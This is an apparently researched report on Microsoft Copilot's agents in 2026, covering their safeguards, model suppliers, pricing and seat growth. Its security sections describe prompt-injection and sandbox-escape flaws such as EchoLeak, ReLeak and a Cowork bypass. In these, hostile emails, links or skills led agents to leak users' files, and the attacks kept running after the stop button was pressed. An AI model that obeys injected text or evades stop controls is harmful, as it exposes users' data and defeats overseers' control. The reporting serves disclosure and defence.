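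Microsoft uses several safeguards for its agents, each meant for a different kind of failure. They work fairly well when an agent has too much access or runs faulty code. They are much less reliable when someone tricks an agent into misusing access it needs for its job, and most of the flaws researchers have found in Copilot involve this kind of misuse.

### Identity and permissions

If a sales manager's agent works under her account and the records show that the account deleted a contract, the company can't easily tell which of them did it. It also can't lock the agent out without locking her out too. Autopilot avoids both problems by acting under its own name. Microsoft manages agents' identities in Entra, the system its business customers use to control who can sign in and what they can reach.

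An identity also lets the company give each agent its own permissions. An Autopilot that keeps a building project on schedule needs the project's folder and calendar, but not the payroll. If the company denies it access to the payroll, neither a mistake nor an attack can reach the payroll through that agent.

Cowork inherits its user's permissions, so an employee can't use it to read files that are closed to her, but a finance director's Cowork can reach a great deal. Many companies have also shared old files more widely than they meant to. An agent that searches everything an employee can open may find, in seconds, a salary list in a forgotten folder that she might never have come across herself.

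Permissions determine what an agent can reach but have little effect on how it uses that access. An agent that needs both the price list and email for its work can still send the price list to the wrong customer.

In October, Microsoft announced controls that respond to an agent's behaviour. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented them as part of E7, a licence for large businesses, and of Project Perception, Microsoft's agent-based security system. In security, an "insider" is someone who already has legitimate access and could misuse it. The controls give an agent access for one task at a time and tighten it as the agent's risk score rises, according to *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026). For example, an agent that normally reads ten files a day and suddenly opens a thousand could lose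 access until someone investigates. A score like this is less likely to catch one harmful email that looks like the others.

Microsoft is also adding Guardian Agents to help restrain other agents. If these also rely on language models, an attacker may be able to mislead them in the same way.

### Sandboxes and approvals

If Code writes a program that deletes every file it finds, the program should find only the files inside its sandbox. But the sandbox can't be completely closed, because the agent has to bring in documents and send out results. The protection therefore depends on how carefully Microsoft controls these transfers, and researchers have twice found ways to get past those controls this year.

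Approval steps are meant to prevent a different mistake, in which the agent does something its user never intended. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that the early-access version of Cowork approved some emails and Teams messages automatically, and that an attacker could exploit this to get a user's files.

PromptArmor, a security company that looks for weaknesses in AI products, wrote that the attack often succeeded even when Cowork ran on Claude Opus 4.7, then among the best models available. Using a more capable model evidently did not remove the need to ask the user. PromptArmor has since published a guide to Cowork's controls, which suggests administrators needed help with them.

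### Logs, labels and a fault without an attacker

An audit log records which account opened, changed or sent something, and when. A log can't stop an agent from breaking a rule by itself, but without one a company may never learn what the agent did or whose data it exposed. Logs are most useful when agents have their own identities, because the entries then show whether a person or an agent acted. Someone also has to read the log or set up alerts, and an agent that works all night can produce a lot of entries.

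A company can use data labels to keep Copilot away from documents that an employee has permission to read, such as the draft terms of a merger. It can label the document confidential and set a rule that tells Copilot not to process such material. This works only for documents that somebody has labelled, so Copilot will treat an unlabelled merger plan like any other Word file.

In January 2026, a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although their employers had set rules against it. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in February and said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

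That reassurance means that Copilot did not show one employee's mail to another. But the rule was meant to keep the emails away from Copilot, whoever was asking. The affected companies had labelled their emails and written their policies correctly, and they could have discovered the fault only by testing whether Copilot followed the policies.

### Agent 365, and what customers must do themselves

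Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025 to help administrators find and restrict agents they might not know about. The console lists a company's agents, shows what they have access to and lets administrators block them. Microsoft sells it separately and as part of E7, the suite it announced alongside Cowork on 9 March. In *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, Kahn (2026) connected that launch with Microsoft's wish to calm investors who feared that AI would eat into software subscriptions.

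Microsoft charges extra for some of the tools that make its agents safer. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), written for small nonprofit organisations, separates the controls that require an E7 licence from those that customers on cheaper licences can already use. A small charity may hold medical or financial records as sensitive as a large company's, but is less likely to have E7 or a full-time administrator.

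| Safeguard | What is in place by default | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Autopilot has one, while Cowork acts as its user | Decide who may have an Autopilot, and remove those nobody needs |
| Permissions | Cowork can reach only what its user can | Correct files shared too widely, and limit each Autopilot to its job |
| Sandbox | Cowork and Code run programs in one | Check any skills and scripts that employees bring in |
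| Approval steps | Cowork asks before most messages and meetings | Set the rules for Autopilot, and train staff to read before approving |
| Audit log | Most business customers have logging switched on | Review the entries and set alerts |
| Data labels | Copilot should follow the company's rules | Define the labels, apply them and write the rules |
| Agent 365 | Nothing without a suitable licence | Buy it, and have someone watch it |
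| Risk-based access | Nothing without a suitable licence | Buy E7 for the controls that require it, and decide how strict to be |

The safeguards built into the agents mostly work from the start, but companies have to set up those that depend on knowing the business. This is sensible, because Microsoft can't know which of a customer's folders contains the merger plans. However, two companies with the same agents may therefore have very different levels of protection.

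Andreou depends on colleagues for most of the controls that would reassure an administrator, including Lamanna for Agent 365 and Abdo, the corporate vice president for identity and network access.

### Why an agent can obey a stranger

A language model receives the user's request, the company's instructions and the contents of an incoming email all as text, and it has no fully reliable way of distinguishing the instructions it should follow from the rest. If an email or web page contains words that look like an instruction, the model may follow them, which is called prompt injection.

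Developers train models to ignore such text, and Microsoft adds filters that try to detect it. Both help, but neither works every time, and an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Traditional software can keep commands and data apart, so programmers can prevent many similar attacks completely. Nobody has yet found an equally dependable way to separate them in language models.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) explains that data theft becomes possible when a system can read private data, takes in text from people who may be hostile, and has some way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He had already seen the same kind of attack in a dozen products, so the weakness isn't unique to Microsoft.

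Copilot meets all three conditions by design. It reads a company's files and incoming mail, and it can produce messages and documents that leave the company. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the theft, but would also eliminate much of the reason to buy Copilot. For example, an assistant that can't read outside email is not much help to someone whose customers write to her every day.

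### What researchers have found

EchoLeak was the first widely reported case. The security company Aim showed in 2025 that an outsider could extract private information from Microsoft 365 Copilot without its user clicking on anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the flaw put emails, spreadsheets and chats at risk. Microsoft told the magazine that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers had been harmed.

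Researchers at another company, Varonis, then found two flaws in consumer Copilot that each exposed personal data after a single click. Reprompt exposed a person's name, location and details from past chats, and the attack continued after the person closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). CoSnitch exposed email and calendars as well as chats, according to Kantra's *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (2026). It exposed more because people could by then connect more of their data to Copilot.

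In June 2026, Varonis showed that the paid business version had a similar weakness, which it named SearchLeak. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, warned in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that a click on a link could expose emails, company files and one-time sign-in codes. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters might not have stopped it. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. The Next Web pointed out that the attack had worked despite the extra protections business customers are supposed to get.

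Cowork had a more serious problem that summer. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reported that an outsider could run commands inside Cowork's sandbox and take anything the agent could reach, including emails, files and chat history. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because programs already running in the background kept going. This may be the most troubling detail for an administrator, because a person who sees an agent misbehaving will naturally press stop and may then assume the danger is over.

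An attack on Cowork could begin with a prompt injection or with a skill that an employee found online. Cowork is meant to follow skills, which tell it how to do its work, and a harmful one can look ordinary. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration of this danger by a speaker from Altered Security, which teaches people to test defences by attacking them. The imaginary victim is the new finance chief of a fast-food chain, who has Cowork summarise newsletters from his private Gmail account every morning and never tells the IT department. His administrator might see Cowork on a list of approved products and still not know he uses it this way.

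In the latest disclosure, on 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim's research team, announced three related flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. An unread email could cause Copilot to leak confidential data the next time its user asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft's filters against prompt injection had not stopped any of the three. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

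One of the ReLeak flaws, rated 8.6 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale, broke the isolation of the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, noted that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves such sandboxes. Another flaw let data escape between one and eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot had ended, even if the employee never opened the document Copilot had made. The employee could hardly have noticed in time to intervene. Antipov adds that agents built in Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

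This table shows how long five of the disclosures remained open after researchers reported them.

| Disclosure | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | By June 2025 | Up to five months |
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | August 2025 | January 2026 | About five months |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About eight months |
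| Sandbox flaw | Copilot Cowork | 24 June 2026 | 19 August 2026 | Eight weeks |
| ReLeak, three flaws | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | Four to sixteen weeks |

Microsoft fixed the business Copilot flaws reported in 2026 faster than the consumer ones, but the fixes still took a few weeks, which is a long time if an attacker knows about a flaw. Customers could do little to speed up the fixes because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. For the same reason, they had nothing to install when Microsoft fixed the ReLeak flaws.

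Researchers found these weaknesses through their own tests. Cato said it knew of no customers that ReLeak had harmed, and ThaiCERT reported no known attacks using SearchLeak. But such thefts can be hard to detect. Ars Technica wrote that Reprompt got past the security software that companies install on their computers, so a victim might have received no alert. The companies that found the flaws sell security products and benefit from publicity, but Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

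Autopilot had no publicly known failure of this kind by 5 December, but early-access customers had only just received it.

### What the safeguards can and can't cover

If an attacker misleads an agent, narrow permissions limit what it can leak, and a separate identity makes the agent easier to trace and shut off. Neither prevents the agent from being misled, so an Autopilot with access to one project can still leak that project's information.

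Companies can lower the risk further by not letting any agent that handles their most valuable data meet all three of Willison's conditions. A law firm could have one agent read outside mail and another work on confidential cases, and block the two from exchanging information. This would be less convenient, because the agent reading a client's email couldn't look up that client's case. The separation would be excessive for most office work, but it is reasonable for files that could ruin a client if they leaked.

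Employees should also treat a skill from the internet like any other program from a stranger, and tell the IT department before they connect a private mailbox to a work agent. A company that forbids every such use may drive people to hide it, as the finance chief in Heil's example did even though no one had forbidden it. It would do better to offer an approved way to get the newsletters summarised.

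### Is the faster pace to blame?

Some of Andreou's employees feared that the rush would lead them to break internal standards, but nobody has publicly traced any of these incidents to it. Researchers reported EchoLeak more than a year before his promotion. Slower releases would not have made Copilot immune to prompt injection, and other companies' products have the same basic weakness.

Cowork's faults are the ones most plausibly caused by fast development. Andreou told Kahn that his teams had built both Cowork and Copilot Tasks "in a matter of weeks". The faults were in Cowork's approval steps and sandbox, which are ordinary software around the model, and longer testing might have caught them. Microsoft did first release Cowork through an early-access programme, which is partly meant to find faults. But it made the agent generally available that summer, so some paying customers may have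 used it before the sandbox fix arrived on 19 August.

Adding features faster can also raise the risk indirectly. Faisal observes that as Copilot became able to display images, write files and run code, each new ability created another way for data to leak. If Microsoft adds such abilities faster, its security staff have more to check in the same time. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents, under human direction, to help find the ReLeak flaws. Attackers can use similar tools, so Microsoft may have less time than it used to before someone finds a flaw in a new feature.

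## Which AI models does Copilot use, and who pays for them?

Copilot ran entirely on OpenAI's models until September 2025. It now uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and software chooses among them for most requests. Microsoft pays Anthropic for the tokens Copilot uses, but reportedly runs OpenAI's models without paying a fee. The choice of model therefore affects Microsoft's profit as well as the quality of the work. Customers pay for a licence and, increasingly, for what their agents do.

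Andreou has little direct control over any of this. Lamanna argued for using a mix of models, and Suleyman's lab builds Microsoft's own models in that mix.

### The first bargain with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion, according to Kahn. In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, and Azure was the only cloud platform that offered them. This was a great advantage in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else.

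But the contract also stopped Microsoft from training models above a certain size. A model's size is the number of adjustable values it contains, and larger models have generally been more capable. Suleyman told Kahn that his team could build only small language models. The first general-purpose model his team tested in public, MAI-1 preview, ranked well down the leaderboards in August 2025, and Microsoft never released it widely.

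Microsoft therefore depended on one supplier and could not build a full replacement. Nadella had seen the danger in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Nadella only minutes beforehand. Altman returned within five days, but people familiar with Nadella's thinking told Kahn that the episode left Nadella shaken. Four months later, he hired Suleyman and the technical staff of Suleyman's start-up, Inflection, in a $650 million deal meant partly to protect Microsoft from its dependence on OpenAI.

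By early 2025 the dependence had become a problem for customers too. Anthropic's Claude models regularly led the rankings, and many businesses preferred them for complex work, but Copilot could not offer them.

### Lamanna's case for paying Anthropic

When Lamanna proposed buying Anthropic's models that summer, Judson Althoff objected to the price. Parekh explains that Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Lamanna recalled that colleagues regarded the idea as "heresy". They also argued that a company with a conviction should stick to it, according to 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a Chinese retelling of The Information's report.

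Althoff had a good point, since the price of a seat is fixed and a fee to Anthropic reduces Microsoft's profit on that seat. The plan could pay for itself only if a better Copilot sold more seats or kept customers who would otherwise have left.

Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Claude was better at the mathematics in Excel and made more attractive PowerPoint slides. Because Lamanna chose these few demonstrations to make his case, they can't show how often Claude would do better. But they covered the two programs customers were complaining about, in which British civil servants had produced poor work with the old Copilot.

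He also warned against "model monogamy", or building Copilot on the assumption that it would always use one company's models. This argument applied whether or not Claude was better. Engineers adapt their software to how their current model behaves, such as how it writes a formula or calls a tool, and each adaptation makes it harder to switch later.

Events have supported the second argument more than the first. OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's within about a year, so a permanent switch to Claude would have left Microsoft paying extra for a lead that had disappeared. Because Copilot could use both, Microsoft was able to move much of the work back to OpenAI's models. Jared Spataro told Fortune in March 2026 that there was "a new king of the hill" at least every 60 days, a remark quoted in IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026).

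### How the mixture has changed

Microsoft added the first Claude models to Copilot on 24 September 2025, offering Claude Opus 4.1 as an alternative to OpenAI's models in Researcher, the tool that compiles long reports (Microsoft, 2025). The table combines IDM's account of the following months with Microsoft's later announcements.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude became an option in Researcher and Copilot Studio |
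| January 2026 | Microsoft switched Claude on by default for business customers outside the EU, the UK and four neighbouring countries |
| May 2026 | Claude became the default model in Excel and PowerPoint |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became the "preferred" model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol joined the choice of models |
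| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol arrived in Cowork |

Microsoft did not say in July whether "preferred" meant that GPT-5.6 would replace Claude as the default in Excel and PowerPoint. Customers in Europe had another reason to be unsure which model they were using. Microsoft promises to keep their data within its EU Data Boundary, and it did not announce that it was bringing Claude inside the boundary until 5 November, according to its list of Copilot news. Until then, an accountant in Paris and one in Chicago could get help from different models under the same licence.

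Office engineers also built an "agent mode" in which models from both companies spend longer reasoning about a job. Lamanna found that it gave better results on almost everything and made it the default in the spring of 2026. 爱范儿 reports that Microsoft's internal measure of customer satisfaction then rose clearly. Claude became the default in two programs at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Claude and how much from the extra reasoning. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, which made the price of each model matter more.

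### The revised agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their contract twice since Lamanna made his proposal. In late 2025, Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company, and received a 27% stake and the right to train large models of its own. Kahn says the looser partnership allowed Microsoft to embrace Anthropic, although Copilot had begun to offer Claude slightly earlier.

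The second revision, in April 2026, ended the remaining exclusivity. Microsoft (2026) set out the main terms:

- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property until 2032, but other companies can now have licences too.
- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
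- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a fixed total.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the third term as compensation for giving up exclusivity. Microsoft had previously paid a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. OpenAI's own payments remain at 20% of revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

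Those payments also no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026) pointed out that under the old terms they would have ended once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Microsoft would therefore have had a strong reason to dispute any announcement that OpenAI had achieved it.

Azure lost the most from the April agreement, since customers can now get OpenAI's models from Amazon or another rival. Copilot kept the right to use the models, which it needed. It no longer has the advantage of being one of the few products with that right, but competition from ChatGPT had already removed much of that advantage.

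### In what sense are OpenAI's models free?

Parekh writes that Microsoft can run OpenAI's models "for free". That means it does not pay OpenAI for each token. It still has to supply the chips and electricity, and it has long been short of computing capacity, so running Copilot leaves less capacity for paying Azure customers.

Microsoft still prefers OpenAI's models because they cost it less to run. Suppose a spreadsheet job needs 10 cents' worth of computing on either an OpenAI model or Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft pays only the 10 cents to run the OpenAI model, but Anthropic might charge it 30 cents to cover computing, research and profit. If the two spreadsheets are equally good, Microsoft saves 20 cents by using OpenAI's model. If Claude gets the job right much more often, the extra 20 cents may be well spent.

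Lamanna followed this reasoning in 2026, making agent mode use OpenAI's models more as they caught up. IDM called the July switch a win for OpenAI, but quality may not have been the only reason. Microsoft would have had good reason to switch even if GPT-5.6 had only matched its rivals.

Some of Copilot's use of OpenAI's models may not be free, however. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft would run GPT-5.6 directly and also reach it through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the connection through which outside companies send requests to a model. Those companies normally pay by the token. If Microsoft does too, it saves less on those requests, or nothing.

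### Microsoft's own models

Suleyman told Kahn in May 2026 that Microsoft would need two to three years to catch up with the leading laboratories. That would be 2028 or 2029, in time to meet his goal of making Microsoft self-sufficient before 2030. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until 2032, so he could miss his estimate by two years and still finish before they expire. But the leading laboratories will also keep improving, and a model that matches today's best would be far behind by 2029. Suleyman's team had about 500 people in the spring and was planning training runs that would draw a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

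Microsoft has started using its own models for narrower tasks. At its Build conference in June, it presented seven models under the MAI name, including its first reasoning model. It was already testing an in-house speech transcription model in Teams and Copilot and adding an in-house image-generating model to PowerPoint. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the company was moving some features to its own models to save money or to meet rules about where data is stored.

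OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's work, so the headline *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) overstated the change. Transcription is a sensible place to start because Microsoft has an enormous number of meetings to transcribe and can easily check whether a cheaper model makes more mistakes.

Seven more models followed in November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that, by Microsoft's measure, the programming model MAI Code 2 is 2% worse at coding than GPT-6.1 Sol but costs about two-fifths as much. It is 4% worse than Claude Opus 5.5 and costs a twentieth as much.

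These are impressive savings if customers find the same thing. But the comparison is Microsoft's own, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. If the missing 2% consists of the hardest bugs, a programmer may still want the more expensive model. GPT-6.1 Sol was also no longer OpenAI's newest model, since Microsoft had added GPT-6.2 Sol to Cowork that same week. Several of the new models are for programming, security or images, so Microsoft can't simply use them for the spreadsheets and reports that Copilot mostly produces.

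### How the router chooses a model

Lamanna's teams built a model router to find the cheapest model that can do a job well. Users see it as a setting called Auto, and Parekh reports that most Office users leave it on. Menard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*, found in July that the long list of GPT models in Copilot Chat was gone and the menu offered only Auto, "Quick response", "Think deeper" and, for some users, Claude Opus. Spataro says employees can still choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model if their company allows it.

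Choosing a model also adds to the cost, because the router has to process the request first. Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, compares using a large language model for such small decisions to "hiring a novelist to sort your mail". Microsoft released a cheaper alternative in October. Jaloza (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, presents it as faster and more accurate than ordinary language models at these decisions.

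Microsoft-Decision-1 takes a description of the situation, a question and a fixed list of options, and rates each option rather than writing an answer. For example, a harness could use it to judge how much reasoning the next step of a job needs. If the model rates "low" far above both "medium" and "high", the harness uses little reasoning for that step. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move*, lists routing requests and checking AI answers among the model's uses.

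By November, Auto in Cowork used a newer version to set the amount of reasoning at every step, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026). For early-access customers, it could also give each Cowork subagent a different model.

#### An invented example with costs

Suppose a weak model costs Microsoft 2 cents per job and a strong one costs 25 cents. Suppose also that 80 of every 100 jobs, such as shortening an email, are easy enough for the weak model, and the other 20 need the strong one.

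| How the jobs are shared out | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | 80 × $0.25 = $20.00 | 20 × $0.25 = $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Perfect routing | 80 × $0.02 = $1.60 | 20 × $0.25 = $5.00 | $6.60 |

Perfect routing saves $18.40 without making any answer worse, but no router is perfect, because a hard job can look easy. Suppose a finance manager asks for the total of three regional forecasts. The request is short, so the router sends it to the weak model, which adds the figures without converting one region's sales from thousands. The manager notices the absurd total, chooses the strong model and asks again.

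Microsoft has wasted 2 cents. The manager has lost perhaps ten minutes, which costs her employer $10 if her time is worth $60 an hour. Two such mistakes in a hundred jobs would cost the employer more than the router saved Microsoft. If she had missed the error, it could have ended up in the company's budget.

The two sides would therefore set the router very differently. If Microsoft counted only its own computing bill, it would try the weak model first unless that model was more than 92% likely to fail, since it risks 2 cents for the chance to save 25. If it also counted the manager's time, it would use the weak model only when the risk of failure was about 2% or less. (Both figures assume that the strong model always succeeds and that she notices every failure.)

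Microsoft has good reason to consider the manager's time, because people stop using an assistant that gives them bad spreadsheets. Lamanna said he wanted to save money without losing quality. According to 爱范儿, the router has clearly improved Microsoft's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. But neither account gives a failure rate, so customers can't tell how often Auto chooses a model that is too weak. Someone doing important work would be sensible to pick a strong model herself.

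### What customers pay

Large companies normally pay $30 a month for each Microsoft 365 Copilot user, on top of their Office licences. Millward (2026) reported in October, in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, that smaller companies can buy Copilot Business plans for $18 to $32, some of which include Office. The most expensive bundle, E7, combines Office, Copilot and tools for managing agents. Parekh gives its price as $99 and describes it as the tier into which Microsoft bundled Cowork.

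These fees no longer cover everything. When Microsoft made Cowork generally available on 16 June, it began charging for the work Cowork does. Kahn describes the new approach as a licence with a limited allowance of tokens and extra charges beyond it. Bishop reported that, with the September super app, Microsoft extended usage charges to Code and Autopilot, which are still in early access, and to some agents that customers build themselves.

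It measures usage in Copilot Credits, which cost about one cent each. For Copilot Business, Microsoft set a default limit of 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month. It gave an example of what that would buy from Cowork in a month:

- four rounds of preparing for and following up customer meetings
- four sessions of sorting an inbox
- four reviews of expected sales
- two responses to requests for proposals
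- one branded pitch deck

That makes 15 jobs at an average of roughly $2.70. That seems a low price for answering a request for proposals, which might otherwise take someone a day, but a less attractive one for sorting an inbox. It also applies only if the first attempt is good enough. Microsoft bills for actual use, so a customer who has Cowork redo a bad pitch deck probably pays for both versions.

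Autopilot could be harder to budget for because it keeps working without new requests. If an Autopilot used five credits each time it checked on a project, and checked every 15 minutes, it would use 160 credits in an eight-hour day and about 3,500 in a working month, nearly the whole limit. Andreou's designers therefore affect customers' bills when they decide how often an agent acts.

A company with 100 Copilot Business users could spend up to $4,000 a month on credits under the default limit. Its licences would cost $1,800 to $3,200, so it could spend more on agents than on licences. Administrators can change the limit or set it to zero, as can the resellers who supply many smaller companies.

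Since 1 December 2026, new Copilot Business seats bought through resellers have come with usage-based billing switched on. Microsoft had planned the change for 2 November but gave resellers another month to test the system. In late November, Digital Royalty's *Anthropic's IPO, Nvidia's Results and Copilot Usage* (2026) was still alerting customers to it. Customers previously had to set up billing on Azure to use the metered agents, but now they have to set the limit to zero if they don't want the charges. The default makes Cowork easier to try, but a small firm with no IT department may not learn how the billing works until its first bill arrives.

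### What does Anthropic cost Microsoft per seat?

Nadella told investors in July that Copilot had 30 million paid users, as Gizchina's *Microsoft Plans Copilot AI "Super App" With Chat, Coding, Cowork, and Autopilots* (2026) reported. At the list price of $30 a month, they would bring in:

30 million × $30 × 12 = $10.8 billion a year

Microsoft's payments to Anthropic for Copilot are set to exceed $2 billion a year, according to Parekh. Spread over the same seats, this comes to:

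$2 billion ÷ 30 million ÷ 12 = about $5.60 per seat per month

On these figures, Anthropic would receive nearly a fifth of the list price. Althoff was right that the models would be expensive, but Microsoft would still have about $24 per seat for its other costs and profit.

The real figure could be quite different. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, and Copilot Business starts at $18. If the average customer paid $20, the seats would bring in $7.2 billion and Anthropic's share would rise to 28%. The number of seats also roughly doubled during 2026, so the average for the year was well below 30 million. If it was 22.5 million, the cost would be about $7.40 per seat.

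Usage-based billing distorts the calculation in the other direction. Claude does some of the work in Cowork, and customers pay for that work separately with credits. The payments to Anthropic therefore include the cost of that work, while the $10.8 billion excludes all income from credits. Microsoft also has to pay for its data centres, its engineers and the computing that OpenAI's models use. The calculation is good enough to show that Anthropic is a large but not ruinous expense for Copilot, though not to show how profitable a seat is.

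The average also hides large differences between users, since an employee who asks for two summaries a week costs Microsoft almost nothing.

### Complaints about agent costs, and the DeepSeek option

Businesses like paying by the seat because they know the bill in advance. Chris Regan, whose company sells Microsoft products in New Jersey, told Millward that usage-based charges for AI had shocked clients, but that the shock had faded after Cowork's general release in June. Demand for Cowork had grown since then. Regan's company earns money by explaining the new charges to customers, so he may view them more favorably than the customers do.

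Microsoft evidently still thought cost was a concern in November. Holmes reported in *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers' AI Costs* that the company was preparing a system on Azure to make AI cheaper for customers to run. At Ignite, Spataro promoted Agent 365 as a way for companies to manage their AI spending.

On the day Cowork went on general sale, Microsoft confirmed to Axios that it was exploring a version of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, as a cheaper alternative to the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizchina's *Microsoft Eyes DeepSeek V4 as Copilot Cowork Costs Spike* (2026) reported a 57-fold difference in price. DeepSeek publishes its models for others to download, so Microsoft could adapt one to office work and run it in its own data centres. Liang's *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* (2026) described the plan in similar terms.

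Hosting the model on Azure would address the most obvious worry, because customers' documents would not have to go to DeepSeek or to China. A company might still worry about habits the model acquired in training, such as how it answers questions about Chinese politics. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft DeepSeek*, expected the plan to attract scrutiny from the Trump administration, and Microsoft sells a lot of software to the American government.

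The 57-times figure also probably overstates what Microsoft would save. It seems to compare the prices outside customers pay, but Microsoft reportedly doesn't pay those prices for the OpenAI models it runs itself. The largest saving would come from replacing Claude, which powered Cowork when it launched. Three weeks after the DeepSeek news, Microsoft made GPT-5.6 the preferred model in Cowork. That change may have achieved part of the saving without the political risk. The models Microsoft announced for Cowork in November all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

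## Has the retooling worked, and how much of the result is Andreou's?

Businesses bought Copilot much faster in 2026 than before. Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats rose from about 15 million to over 30 million in the first half of the year, and Microsoft says people also use the product more. But the latest seat count is from June, before Andreou's team merged the two apps or released the super app. The earlier growth probably came more from better models, a new bundle and harder selling, which were mostly other executives' work.

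### Paid seats in 2026

Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2023 but did not disclose the number of paid seats until 28 January 2026, when it told investors that it had 15 million (Microsoft, 2026). That was 3.33% of all business seats for Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026).

Two more figures followed, in April and July. Each came with a quarter's results, so it most likely describes the last day of that quarter. The table compares all the figures with 450 million Microsoft 365 seats.

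| End of quarter | Announced | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% | Not published |
| 31 March 2026 | 29 April 2026 | Over 20 million | 4.4% | About 5 million |
| 30 June 2026 | 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | 6.7% | About 10 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 28 October 2026 | No figure | Unknown | Unknown |

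The number of Microsoft 365 seats has also grown. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put it at 470 million in October, which would lower the June share to about 6.4%. Many of those seats belong to frontline workers, such as shop staff, who may rarely create documents or spreadsheets. The share among office workers is therefore higher, though Microsoft doesn't publish it.

The January count covers only businesses that pay for the full assistant. It leaves out consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat through an ordinary Microsoft 365 licence (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). Nadella said there were "multiples more" of these Chat users at work.

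Articles about Copilot often give a seat figure without its date. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, Law (2026) reported the figure on 30 July, the day after Nadella announced it. Parekh repeated it in mid-October, when it was three and a half months old. Herrera wrote on 27 June that about 4.5% of Microsoft 365 customers paid for Copilot, which matches the March count. By 30 June the share was nearer 7%.

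### Did growth speed up after March?

Copilot gained about 5 million seats from January to March, which raised the total by a third, and about 10 million from April to June, which raised it by half. Andreou took over on 17 March, two weeks before that first quarter ended, so the faster growth came almost entirely after his promotion.

Sales were already accelerating, however. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that seat additions were 250% higher than a year earlier, or 3.5 times as many. If it had just added 5 million, it must have added about 1.4 million in the same months of 2025. Quarterly additions had therefore more than tripled before Andreou could have had much effect on them, and they then doubled in his first full quarter.

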